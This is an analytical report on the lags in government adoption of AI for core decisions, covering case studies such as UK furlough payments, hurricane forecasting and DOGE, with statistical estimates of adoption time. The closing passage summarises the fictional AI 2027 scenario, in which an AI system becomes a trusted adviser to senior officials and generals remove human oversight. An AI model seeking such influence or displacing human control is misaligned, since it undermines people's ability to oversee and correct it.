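Other agencies are using AI at other stages. The Treasury reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used the SweetREX tool in regulatory decisions, according to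 the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes SweetREX, says it can pick rules to eliminate, analyse comments and draft the final rule, leaving approval to people at the agency.

Nobody outside government can count how many rules agencies have written with AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI on particular rules and that readers can't reliably detect it. Someone who wants to challenge a rule in court for its use of AI therefore can't tell which rule to challenge, according to her abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling thinks agencies can legitimately use AI and other outside helpers, but that people should make the policy choices.

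That distinction is hard to apply to a preamble, the part of a rule that gives the agency's reasons. One employee recalled that the presenter at the Transportation Department called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". But courts often judge a rule by its stated reasons. If officials choose a speed limit for freight trains and AI turns their reasons into readable prose, the software is at level two. But if AI also invents the reasons, the agency may never have tested whether its choice makes sense.

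### Job applicants

OPM issued its memo on hiring in August 2026 because it thought agencies were being too cautious about AI. The federal government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, according to OPM. Many agencies had assumed that any AI used in hiring was high-impact, but the memo treats several common uses as generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements and summarising applications, provided an official independently reviews the evidence.

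Rankings are the hardest case. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and each application takes ten minutes to read. An official would need about 67 hours to read them all, but little more than three hours to read only the 20 that software ranks highest. The ranking alone then eliminates the other 380 applicants, however carefully the official chooses among the 20.

OPM partly addresses this. An official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certify the result. If that isn't possible, the agency should treat the use as high-impact. But officials may review a summary of how the scores came about, and each agency decides whether its own review is good enough. An applicant ranked 300th has no easy way to find out whether a person read their application.

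Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. He said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can greatly affect the outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. OPM would presumably reply that independent review is itself a safeguard, but that is true only if officials have time to do it.

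### Do officials change what the software proposes?

The federal inventories don't show how often officials reject the software's proposals, and no government seems to have published that figure for a language model used on core decisions. The best evidence comes from older systems, where the rejection rate varies greatly.

In Poland, job centres used a questionnaire and a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The foundation attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the program was objective. Poland dropped the system in 2019. In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violent partners. Officers kept its rating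 in about 95% of cases, according to an outside audit that the Eticas Foundation published in 2022. Judges in Cook County, by contrast, departed from the recommendations of a pretrial risk score about 85% of the time.

The difference may come partly from who does the reviewing. Judges are independent and used to giving their own reasons, whereas a clerk may have to justify disagreeing with the software to a manager. Its design can add to this pressure. Britain's Home Office has a tool that suggests which immigration cases to pursue, and officials must write an explanation if they reject a suggestion but not if they accept it, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained.

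A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helped researchers test whether staff really review software's recommendations, which rates of agreement alone can't show. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family, and for a time the software miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

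These workers were therefore using their own judgment, and they could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. An official who sees only an AI summary of a file is much less likely to notice an error. Language models also generate explanations for their proposals, and a fluent but mistaken explanation may be harder to reject than a mistaken number.

Staff cuts make careful review harder. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring and with as few privileges as possible. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured keeping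 people involved. He compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child and said whoever hands it over remains responsible, Will reported.

Both men work in IT and were talking mainly about security, so neither was proposing how to decide benefit claims. But the same shortage affects other work. When ProPublica reported the Transportation Department's plan to have staff check AI-drafted rules, the department had already lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. An agency that short of staff could slip from level three to level four without changing its inventory entry.

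## When have governments moved fast, and at what cost?

Governments have sometimes put new software into core decisions within weeks. Britain took a month to build a system to pay furloughed workers' wages, and Ukraine used an existing app to pay people who lost work after Russia invaded. Both governments already held much of the data they needed and kept the rules simple. Britain also accepted fraud and error that cost billions of pounds. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, also spread within weeks, but mostly for office work.

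### Britain's furlough payments

On 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the British government announced that it would pay 80% of the wages of workers whose employers sent them home, up to £2,500 a month each. Claims opened on 20 April. The tax authority's IT staff finished the work in four weeks, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). The staff said a major project normally took 18 to 21 months and a small one 8 to 13. A second scheme, for the self-employed, opened 48 days after its announcement.

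The two schemes received more than 2.5 million claims in the week of 11 May. The authority paid 99.5% of furlough claims and 97.5% of self-employed claims within six working days. Officials can't have read most claims at that rate, so the software was probably at level five of adoption for most claimants.

The tax authority already had employers' payroll records and the tax returns of the self-employed, so it could limit the schemes to taxpayers it had records for. It used an existing supplier contract instead of running a new competition. Staff who had prepared for Britain's exit from the EU brought their methods for managing urgent projects. One very senior official was responsible for the result. The people designing the policy worked closely with those who would run it, which helped them avoid rules that the authority could not apply in time.

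Officials also skipped or postponed many of the usual checks. They had no time for a full business case or a detailed comparison of costs and benefits. The head of the tax authority received formal written advice on the furlough scheme's legality and value for money only after the government had announced it. The authority had no power to recover overpayments until July, three months after it began paying.

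As many as 2.9 million people could not use the schemes. Ministers chose to exclude about 1.6 million of them, including self-employed people with profits above £50,000. The other 1.3 million missed out mainly because of gaps in the tax records. Someone who became self-employed in the summer of 2019, for instance, had not yet filed a return that could prove it.

The software could not detect whether furloughed staff had stopped working. In the auditors' survey, 9% of furloughed employees said they had worked at their employer's request, which broke the rules. The authority considered contacting employees directly but decided there were too many. The Evening Times reported a later estimate of between £3.2 billion and £6.3 billion in fraud and error across the schemes. The authority expected its recovery taskforce to bring in £623 million, down from its first forecast of £800 million to £1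 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022).

Most comparable countries paid employers even sooner. The auditors looked at nine, and eight of them, including Germany and France, already had a scheme they could adapt.

The furlough system shows that a government can build software for a core decision in a month, but it is weak evidence that one could replace a pension system that quickly. The scheme was new and temporary, so engineers did not have to move old cases or reproduce decades of exceptions.

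### American unemployment benefits

On 27 March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended them by 13 weeks and created a new benefit for people the regular system did not cover, such as the self-employed. Each state had to put these changes into its own system. According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), the first payment took an average of 25 days for the supplement, 38 for the new benefit and 50 for the extension, and the slowest first payment took 111 days.

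By that measure, the average state was about as fast as Britain, where the furlough scheme took 31 days to open and then up to six working days to pay. But a first payment shows only that a system has started to work. The inspector general examined 12 states closely. For the new benefit, nine of them missed the usual standard of paying 87% of successful claimants within 21 days, and the other three could not supply usable data.

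Unemployment claims rose to ten times their earlier level within three weeks, which would have strained any system, but old software made the delays worse. States with modernised systems started the new programmes faster, according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, found that the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in states that still processed claims in COBOL than in states that had replaced it. Credit and debit card spending also fell by 2.8 points more in the COBOL states, which Navarrete estimates made the US economy at least $40 billion smaller.

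COBOL states tended to vote Democratic and to be more cautious about the virus, which could have reduced spending even without delays in claims. Navarrete adjusts for this using the 2016 vote, but that may not remove the whole effect. The finding about delays is harder to attribute to other differences between the states, because COBOL states had fewer very long delays than the others before the pandemic. Their old systems handled ordinary work well but failed when claims surged and the rules changed.

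Old software also influenced the law. An adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that policymakers would have preferred to raise the share of lost wages that benefits replaced. They expected states to take too long to reprogram their systems, so they gave everyone the same $600. As a result, the typical recipient got more from benefits than from their previous job.

States paid late and also made more mistakes. The inspector general found that 40% of the states that responded had not made all the required checks, such as comparing claimants with employers' lists of new hires. California removed a fraud-prevention tool, according to Nextgov's *Tech woes and fraud top the list of unemployment system issues* (2021). Payment errors rose from 9.2% of payments in fiscal 2020 to 18.9%, or $78.1 billion, in fiscal 2021, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). Relaxing checks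 therefore doesn't guarantee speed if the underlying system can't keep up.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has adopted AI quickly without an emergency law or looser standards. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters publish an official forecast of the storm's track and strength. Officials use the forecast to decide whether to order evacuations, though the forecast is not a core decision.

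The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, the same month Google DeepMind opened its hurricane forecasts to the public. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the tools that blend several models into one forecast, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model went from public release to regular use in forecasting in about a year. Preparation took longer, since the center worked with Google on the model and spent 2024 and 2025 learning how far to trust AI tools, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

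DeepMind's model did well immediately. In 2025 it slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and beat the official eastern Pacific forecast from two to five days ahead, according to the center's own scores in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Its lead grew in 2026, when its track errors through 6 September were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones.

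The center can measure such differences because every forecast soon meets a known result. The track error is the distance between where the forecast put the storm and where it actually went. The center also calculates a skill score:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b

e_f is the forecast's error, and e_b is the error of a very simple model that uses only how the storm is moving and how past storms behaved. If the simple model misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 56, the forecast's skill is 72%, the same as the official Atlantic forecast's skill at 48 hours in 2025.

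The center issued 538 forecasts in the two oceans in 2025, each with up to eight positions from 12 hours to five days ahead. The formal scores come after the season, but forecasters can see within hours whether a model is going wrong. A benefits office, by contrast, may wait a year for an appeal to show that a refusal was wrong, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

Frequent scoring also exposes bad models. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but was worse at predicting storm strength than simple averages of past storms, Local 10 reports. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength forecasts by two-thirds in tests on the previous season.

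Because a forecaster makes the final decision, the center could start using DeepMind's model before fully trusting it. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. If a storm's predicted track suddenly shifts towards another city, the forecaster can wait for the next run before changing the official forecast. Having a forecaster decide also makes it easier to accept a model that nobody can fully explain. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that not knowing why the model is right makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".

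Giving forecasters the final word may now be making the official forecast less accurate. Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the center's own track scores for 2025 don't fully support this, and the 2026 results support it even less. Part of the gap arises because forecasters deliberately change the track gradually, since a city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track was more accurate overall but jumped around much more than the official one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

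Forecasters also still help predict storm strength. When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind's model predicted the track best but was less accurate than the official forecast on strength, Meszaros reports. The scores can't show whether forecasters have found the right balance, because they measure distances and wind speeds, not how well evacuations went. After almost 18 months, AI is still at level three in hurricane forecasting, even though it has beaten the official track forecast two years in a row.

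### Ukraine at war

Ukraine launched Diia, an app for identity documents and public services, in February 2020. In December 2021 the government began using it to give 1,000 hryvnias to people vaccinated against Covid-19. In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded, the government used the same payment service to offer 6,500 hryvnias, then about $220, to workers and sole traders who had lost income in regions with fighting. Millions of people already had the app, and the state knew where they worked and how to pay them.

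Compensation for damaged homes took much longer. People could report damage through Diia within about a month of the invasion, but they could not apply for repair grants through it until May 2023. Before the government could decide whom to pay and how much, parliament had to pass a law on compensation and local commissions had to assess the damage.

The armed forces also used software before the government had formally approved it. Volunteers and soldiers had spent years developing Delta, which shows enemy positions on a shared map, and units relied on it in the first weeks of the invasion. The government approved its use across the defence forces only in February 2023, whereas in peacetime approval would normally come before use.

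Ukraine's speed also carried risks. Many of Diia's services depend on a few central registers, and in December 2024 a cyberattack on the justice ministry's registers disabled some of those services for weeks. Most accounts of Diia and Delta come from the officials and developers who built them, and there seems to be no independent audit of the wartime payments comparable to the British one.

### DOGE

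President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 with a mandate to modernise federal technology and cut waste, and it moved quickly. Wired reported that new leaders at GSA linked to DOGE sped up work on a chatbot that staff had already started, and that about 1,500 employees had it by March. DOGE staff also built tools to help decide which rules and contracts to scrap.

ProPublica examined one of these tools in June 2025. A DOGE engineer with no experience in health care or government had quickly written a program that used language models to pick contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract, and it valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The department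 said its staff reviewed the decisions, and the engineer said nobody should simply do what his code recommended. The software was therefore at level three or four, depending on how thorough those reviews were.

DOGE's savings claims are also doubtful. By October 2025 its website claimed $214 billion in savings. That summer, Politico had checked $32.7 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and found that the real figure was about $1.4 billion, largely because DOGE had counted the most a contract could cost instead of what the government was likely to spend.

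Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE slowed the AI adoption it was meant to speed up. Agencies had recently hired many AI specialists, who were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation. DOGE presented AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave staff a reason to resist it quietly. Its pursuit of sensitive data made agencies warier of sharing data, and several courts found that its staff had not shown a legitimate need for the private records they used.

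Some evidence suggests that the U.S. federal government can move quickly. Agencies listed far more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, and most of the largest gave chatbots to many of their staff. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while a lawsuit over them continued. That summer OPM moved federal retirement applications online, after decades of processing them on paper in an old mine in Pennsylvania. DOGE had made this a priority, though OPM had already been testing the online form.

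None of this shows what would have happened without DOGE. The growth in listed uses and chatbot accounts mostly measures access, which leaders can expand quickly by order. Brookings' argument is more convincing for deeper adoption, which requires staff willing to rely on the software and specialists to integrate it. But Brookings does not measure adoption before and after DOGE's cuts, so its conclusion is plausible but unproven.

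### Which conditions made the difference?

| Case | Emergency | Data ready to use | One accountable owner | Quick feedback | Tolerance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British furlough payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | On delays, but not on fraud | High |
| US unemployment benefits | Yes | Only for some claimants | No | On delays, but not on fraud | High in practice |
| Hurricane forecasts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | High for one model, low for the official forecast |
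| Ukraine's Diia payments | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Probably high |
| DOGE's contract tool | No | Partly | Unclear | No | High |

An emergency can speed up funding, buying and approval, but it does not explain which governments succeeded. Britain and the American states faced the same pandemic with different results, and the hurricane center moved quickly in ordinary times.

In all three successes, the data was ready to use. Ready data also made Robodebt possible, so it helps a government move fast whether or not its decisions are lawful. Putting one organization in charge seems to help too. In the United States, responsibility for the new benefits was split between the Department of Labor and more than 50 states and territories. But states with newer systems did better under the same arrangement, so the split can't be the whole explanation.

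Whether officials got quick feedback best distinguishes the fast projects that worked from those that did harm. British managers had regular figures on how many claims they had paid, and they paid nearly all of them on time. They did worst on fraud, and they did not expect to know its full extent until the end of 2021 at the earliest. The contract tool's mistakes came to light mainly because a journalist obtained the code.

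Governments tolerated errors in both the successes and the failures, and the harm depended on who bore the mistakes. Taxpayers in general bore most of Britain's overpayments, while Robodebt's mistakes fell on people who had little money and often had no way to prove that they owed nothing.

The table covers only a few well-known cases, and nobody seems to have counted the emergency systems that governments started and never finished. Readers can use it to identify conditions that may matter, but not to estimate how often those conditions lead to success.

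The fast payment systems also involved easier decisions than most benefits offices face. Britain paid a fixed percentage of wages, Congress added the same $600 to every claim, and Ukraine offered a single flat sum. None of these calculations required deciding whether an employer or a former employee was telling the truth about why a job had ended.

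## How can these records be turned into an estimate?

A large agency takes roughly three years to get half its staff using a general AI assistant, seven years to put an advisory tool into most decisions of one type, and thirteen years to let software make most of those decisions alone. These are central estimates with wide ranges, counted from the release of the first product that can do the job. Most of the inputs are judgments, because governments have rarely recorded how long each step takes.

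### Choosing past cases

The obstacles an agency meets depend mainly on the level of adoption. An agency that uses a chatbot to tidy letters avoids most of the work that a program for settling claims requires. How fast governments adopted earlier AI, or how fast chatbots have spread, can therefore be a poor guide to how fast governments will adopt AI for core decisions.

GenAI.mil is therefore a good precedent for giving tax officials an assistant, but it is almost no help in estimating how soon software will assess their cases, even if both use the same model. Project Maven, Kentucky's pretrial risk scores, and the formula that selects tax returns for audit are better precedents for an advisory tool.

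For software that decides alone, the closest cases are Australia's Robodebt and Britain's furlough payments. Both applied simple arithmetic to data the government already held. The thirteen-year estimate is for harder decisions that involve weighing conflicting evidence, and there is no real precedent for software making those alone.

Differences in technology still matter to the estimate. A language model can read a scanned letter, which Robodebt's program could not, but the reasons for its output are harder to check than a division by 26. The best way to account for such differences is to choose the cases first and then lengthen or shorten particular stages. Choosing only cases with similar technology would yield mostly office chatbots, which are governments' most common use of language models.

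### Why typical durations don't add up

A project with three consecutive stages that each typically take a year will usually take more than three years, because a stage can overrun by several years but can finish at most a year early.

A lognormal distribution describes such durations well. The logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, so the duration can't be negative and is occasionally very long. If a stage has a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 0.8, it will take between about four months and 2.8 years eight times out of ten. The mean duration is exp(0.8²/2), or 1.38 years.

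The mean total for three such stages is the sum of their means, about 4.1 years, whether or not the stages are independent. The median total isn't always the sum of the medians. If the stages are independent, the median total is about 3.6 years, and the project takes more than three years about two times out of three.

Stages that run side by side cause another problem. An agency can seek security approval while engineers connect the software to its records, but it can't start using the software until both are finished. If each stage has a median of one year and the same spread as before, the slower of the two has a median of about 1.5 years. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example from a building project in which two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is only 36%. A third such test lowers it to 22%.

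Real schedules have many more of these meeting points. In the Coast Guard project that GAO describes, one delivery date depended on 57 converging tasks. Even if each task independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all 57 would be on time is only 56%.

The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random duration for every stage, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times to see how the totals vary. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* does this with a low, a likely and a high figure for each task, such as two, three and five days to tile a kitchen and bathroom. The distribution it uses has a fixed maximum, which works less well for government software because the longest possible duration is harder to predict. In 2009 few people would have set 17 years as the maximum for replacing the IRS master file, and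 the IRS has now exceeded that.

### Counting unfinished projects

A sample of finished projects makes governments look faster than they are, because it leaves out projects that are still running. For example, in 2019 GAO described five successful replacements of old systems, chosen from 94 that agencies had put forward. They included a Treasury system for collecting overdue debts and a Social Security system for tracking people who manage benefits on someone else's behalf. The five projects took from just under three years to about four and a half.

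One such project is the Department of Veterans Affairs' replacement of its benefits system. In *VA's benefits system overhaul is running into some familiar problems*, Graham (2026) reports that an audit found weaknesses in planning, cost estimates and oversight that could put the project further behind schedule. Nobody knows how long it will take, but the time it has already taken can still inform the estimate.

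The Kaplan–Meier estimator makes use of this information. Medical researchers often use it to study how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. For software projects, it estimates the share still unfinished after time t:

S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers every time tᵢ, up to t, at which a project finished. The number of projects that finished at tᵢ is dᵢ, and the number of unfinished projects that researchers were still following just before tᵢ is nᵢ. A censored project counts in nᵢ until its data end, as *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains.

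For example, the records might cover five projects. Three finish after two, four and six years. The other two are unfinished when the data end. One of them started late and has run for three years, and the other has run for seven.

| Years since start | Unfinished projects still followed (nᵢ) | Finished (dᵢ) | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
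| 6 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The finished projects took four years on average. But the estimated share of projects still unfinished first falls below half in year six, so the estimated median completion time is six years.

The method assumes that a censored project is as likely to finish later as any other project that had lasted as long. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) warns that the method fails if cases leave the data for reasons connected with the outcome, as when patients withdraw from a trial because they are getting worse. Cancelled software projects create the same problem, because agencies tend to cancel the ones that are going badly. It is safer to count a cancelled project as never finishing.

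### The ten critical systems

GAO picked ten critical systems in June 2019 and later reported that agencies had replaced three of them by February 2025, five years and eight months later. The other seven projects were still going, according to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), so none counts as cancelled.

GAO has not published the dates when the three finished, but the estimate for February 2025 does not depend on them. If they finished one at a time, the calculation is:

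S = 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 70%

This is just the share of the ten that remained unfinished. As Clark and colleagues point out, the estimator always gives this fraction when nobody has dropped out of the data early. The median is longer than five years and eight months, but we can't tell from the data how much longer.

With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share finished by February 2025 would run from 7% to 65%, even if they were a random sample of similar systems. They were not a random sample, because GAO chose them for their bad condition. The time is also measured from when GAO named the systems, although some of the projects had begun years earlier.

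FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) identifies the three finished projects as those of the Small Business Administration, OPM and the Defense Department. In 2019 the agencies had expected them to cost about $750,000, $10 million and $12 million, far less than the $1.6 billion the IRS expected to spend on its taxpayer system. The Air Force, which ran the Defense Department's project, had planned to move its system to the cloud first and convert the COBOL later, so some of the old code may have survived the replacement.

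The systems for taxpayers, students and Social Security beneficiaries, which matter most for core decisions, were all unfinished. Zero out of three is also weak evidence, because if such systems each had a 60% chance of being finished by then, all three would be unfinished about 6% of the time.

Agencies' own deadlines could fill in the rest of the curve, but they are unreliable. The Department of Education expected to finish in September 2025 and the Department of Transportation in 2026, FedScoop reported. If both did, half of the ten projects took about seven years or less from June 2019. But in 2019 the Interior Department planned to replace its control system for dams and power plants by January 2020, and in 2025 the deadline for what appears to be the same system was August 2027. The Department of Health and Human Services expected in 2019 to finish within five years, and in 2025 it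 still expected to need about ten more.

A larger sample would improve the estimate more than a better formula. The Technology Modernization Fund has paid for dozens of projects, which GAO lists in an appendix to its 2026 report. Of the 24 that were supposed to save money, six were complete by June 2025, according to Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026). The 24 projects started in different years, so 25% isn't the completion rate at any particular age. With a start date and an end date for each project, anyone could run the Kaplan–Meier calculation.

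### Building the three estimates

The lag T is the sum of the stages an agency has to complete in order, plus the longer of the two that can run side by side:

T = D + B + max(A, C) + R

D is the time an agency takes to decide it wants the software. B covers finding the money and signing a contract, A covers security and legal approval, and C is the work of connecting the software to case records. R is the time from first use until the software is routine. That point is different for each kind of adoption:

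- For a general assistant, half of a large agency's staff have used it for work.
- For an advisory tool, officials consult it in most decisions of one type.
- For a system that decides, it settles most decisions of one type without a person.

The end point for the assistant is lenient because someone who has tried a chatbot once counts as a user. Agencies rarely publish better usage data.

The table gives the median for each stage in years, and whether it comes from records or from judgment.

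| Stage | General assistant | Advisory tool | System that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: deciding to buy | 1, judged | 1, judged | 1, judged |
| B: money and contract | 0.25, measured | 1, judged | 2, judged |
| A: approval | 0.5, measured | 0.75, judged | 2, judged |
| C: connection to records | None | 1.5, judged | 4, measured |
| R: routine use | 0.5, measured | 2, judged | 3, judged |

Only four of the 14 inputs are measured, and three of those are for the assistant. Its contract time of 0.25 years is the Pentagon's median of 90 days for small new contracts. Its approval time is rounded and based mainly on ChatGPT's wait of about seven months to join GenAI.mil. The last of the three is based on how long it took for half the Pentagon's staff to try that platform, which was about six months, but this is a single case and everyone was under orders to log in.

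The estimate of four years to connect a system that makes decisions is based on completed replacements, such as that of the American housing department's mainframe. Four years is too short for the largest systems, as the ten critical systems suggest. It may be too long for an agency that keeps its old system and adds a layer of connecting programs.

The inputs set by judgement also start from records where possible. The estimate allows an advisory tool one year for money and a contract, because an agency with spare funds needs about four months and one that has to ask for a new budget line needs at least 19. It allows two more years for the tool to reach routine use, which is longer than the Dutch tax authority took (less than one year) and shorter than Maven took (six to eight). For a system that decides, it allows two years for approval, so that a legislature has time to authorise it, and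 three years to reach routine use, though that last figure is close to a guess.

The log standard deviation of 0.8 for every stage is also a judgment. The totals come from a shortcut that avoids simulation by adding the means and variances of the parts and treating the total as lognormal. For the three equal stages described earlier, this also gives a median of 3.6 years.

| Kind of adoption | Stage medians simply added, years | Central estimate, years | Eight times out of ten, years |
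|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 5.2 |
| Advisory tool | 5.5 | 7.1 | 3.9 to 12.6 |
| System that decides, if the law comes to allow it | 10 | 12.9 | 7.1 to 23.6 |

The decimals make small changes visible when the assumptions vary, and they don't reflect real precision.

These ranges are probably too narrow. They treat the stages as independent, but an agency that is short of staff tends to be slow at everything. If all the stages in an agency were fast or slow together, the median total would equal the sum of the stage medians. The central estimate for an advisory tool would then fall to 5.5 years, and its range would widen to between 2 and 15 years. Real agencies probably fall between these two cases. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about the inputs, which is considerable because ten of them are judgments.

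### Checking the estimates against known cases

The time before GenAI.mil's launch is a fairer test of the model than its total lag, because one of the model's inputs came from GenAI.mil. For deciding, buying and approval together, the model gives a median of about 2.0 years and a range of 1.0 to 4.3. The Pentagon opened the platform three years after ChatGPT's release, which is slower than the median but well within the range.

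Maven took six to eight years to go from first use in the field to routine use. The model's estimate for approval, connection and routine use of an advisory tool is about 4.3 years, with a range of 2.0 to 9.1. Maven was slower than that estimate but within the range, and its engineers were still building much of the software during those years. This is a weak test of the model because Maven's history also influenced the judgment about routine use.

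The model leaves out the time the public takes to adopt a new system, because it assumes that an agency can change its own procedures without waiting for the public. The IRS took four years to expand electronic tax filing from its first pilot in 1986 to a nationwide service, close to the 4.3 years that the model allows for similar stages. Taxpayers then took another 15 years to file half of their returns electronically. A tool that works only if claimants change their habits would need an extra stage, which could be longer than all the others.

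Some governments have also moved much faster than the model's range for a system that decides, which starts at seven years. Robodebt reached level five for many people in about a year, and Britain built its furlough system in a month. Both systems had simple rules and data that was already available, and the Australian government skipped the legal check that should have stopped Robodebt. A government automating a simple calculation can therefore move much faster than these estimates suggest.

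### Varying the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the new central estimate in years.

| Assumption | General assistant | Advisory tool | System that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| AI halves the time for B and C | 2.6 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| AI makes B and C instant | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| A crisis removes D, B and A | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| C takes twice as long | 2.7 | 8.7 | 16.9 |
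| R takes twice as long | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| 30% chance that the law never allows it | 2.7 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| 50% chance that the law never allows it | 2.7 | 7.1 | No central estimate |

AI could shorten buying by drafting requests and comparing offers, and it could shorten connection by writing and testing code. If it halved the time for both, an agency would get a decision-making system about three years sooner. Even if AI made both instant, the central estimate would be seven years, because the agency would still have to decide it wanted the system, get legal permission and come to rely on it. Making both instant is unrealistic, because buying would still depend on a budget that Congress passes once a year.

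Officials could also come to trust very capable AI sooner where they can quickly see whether it was right, as the US National Hurricane Center could with DeepMind's forecasts. Halving R for an advisory tool would lower its estimate from 7.1 to 5.9 years. But benefits offices learn of their mistakes much more slowly, so there is less reason to expect much faster trust there.

A crisis affects assistants most, because it removes every stage except persuading people to use them. It does less for systems that make decisions, because old records are still hard to connect, as the American states that still ran COBOL found in 2020. Britain did far better than the estimate in the crisis row because its tax authority already held the data and paid most claims without anyone reading them, which also removed most of C and R.

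The law affects the estimates differently, because it can stop a project permanently. If p is the chance that the law never allows a system to decide, and F(t) is the chance of finishing by time t if it does, the overall chance of finishing by time t is:

(1 − p) × F(t)

The central estimate is the time when the overall chance reaches 50%. It is 17 years if p is 30% and about 20 years if p is 40%. If p is 50% or more, the overall chance never rises above 50%, so there is no central estimate, however fast the other stages are.

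The assumption that most affects the estimate therefore depends on the kind of adoption. For an assistant, it is how long an agency takes to decide it wants one. Doubling that time raises the estimate from 2.7 to 3.8 years, more than doubling any other single stage would. For an advisory tool, it is how long officials take to rely on the software. For a system that makes the decisions itself, it is whether the law will ever permit it, which affects the estimate more than any other assumption in the model.

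Past records are little help in setting p. Germany's parliament could lift its ban on automating discretionary decisions in a single session. In the United States, the main risk is that a court stops a particular system after it has started. A sensible value for p could therefore be well below 30% for American tax assessments and above 50% for discretionary German permits.

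## What do the lags imply for scenarios of rapid AI-driven government?

The lags make it unlikely that AI will decide most of a large government's benefit, tax or visa cases within a few years of becoming good enough to do so. They are much weaker evidence against a president and a few ministers coming to rely on AI advice, because those people need little more than a login to start using it.

### What four accounts assume

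In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to build better AI. In late 2026 the Pentagon begins contracting with OpenBrain directly, but bureaucracy and procurement slow the integration. A year later OpenBrain has Agent-5, a system that can quickly teach itself to outdo the top experts in almost any field. In the ending where the race with China continues, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 by December 2027, and most do so for hours a day. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By mid-2028 copies of Agent-5 in government are managing job losses across the economy, and generals have put aside their discomfort at taking people out of the loop.

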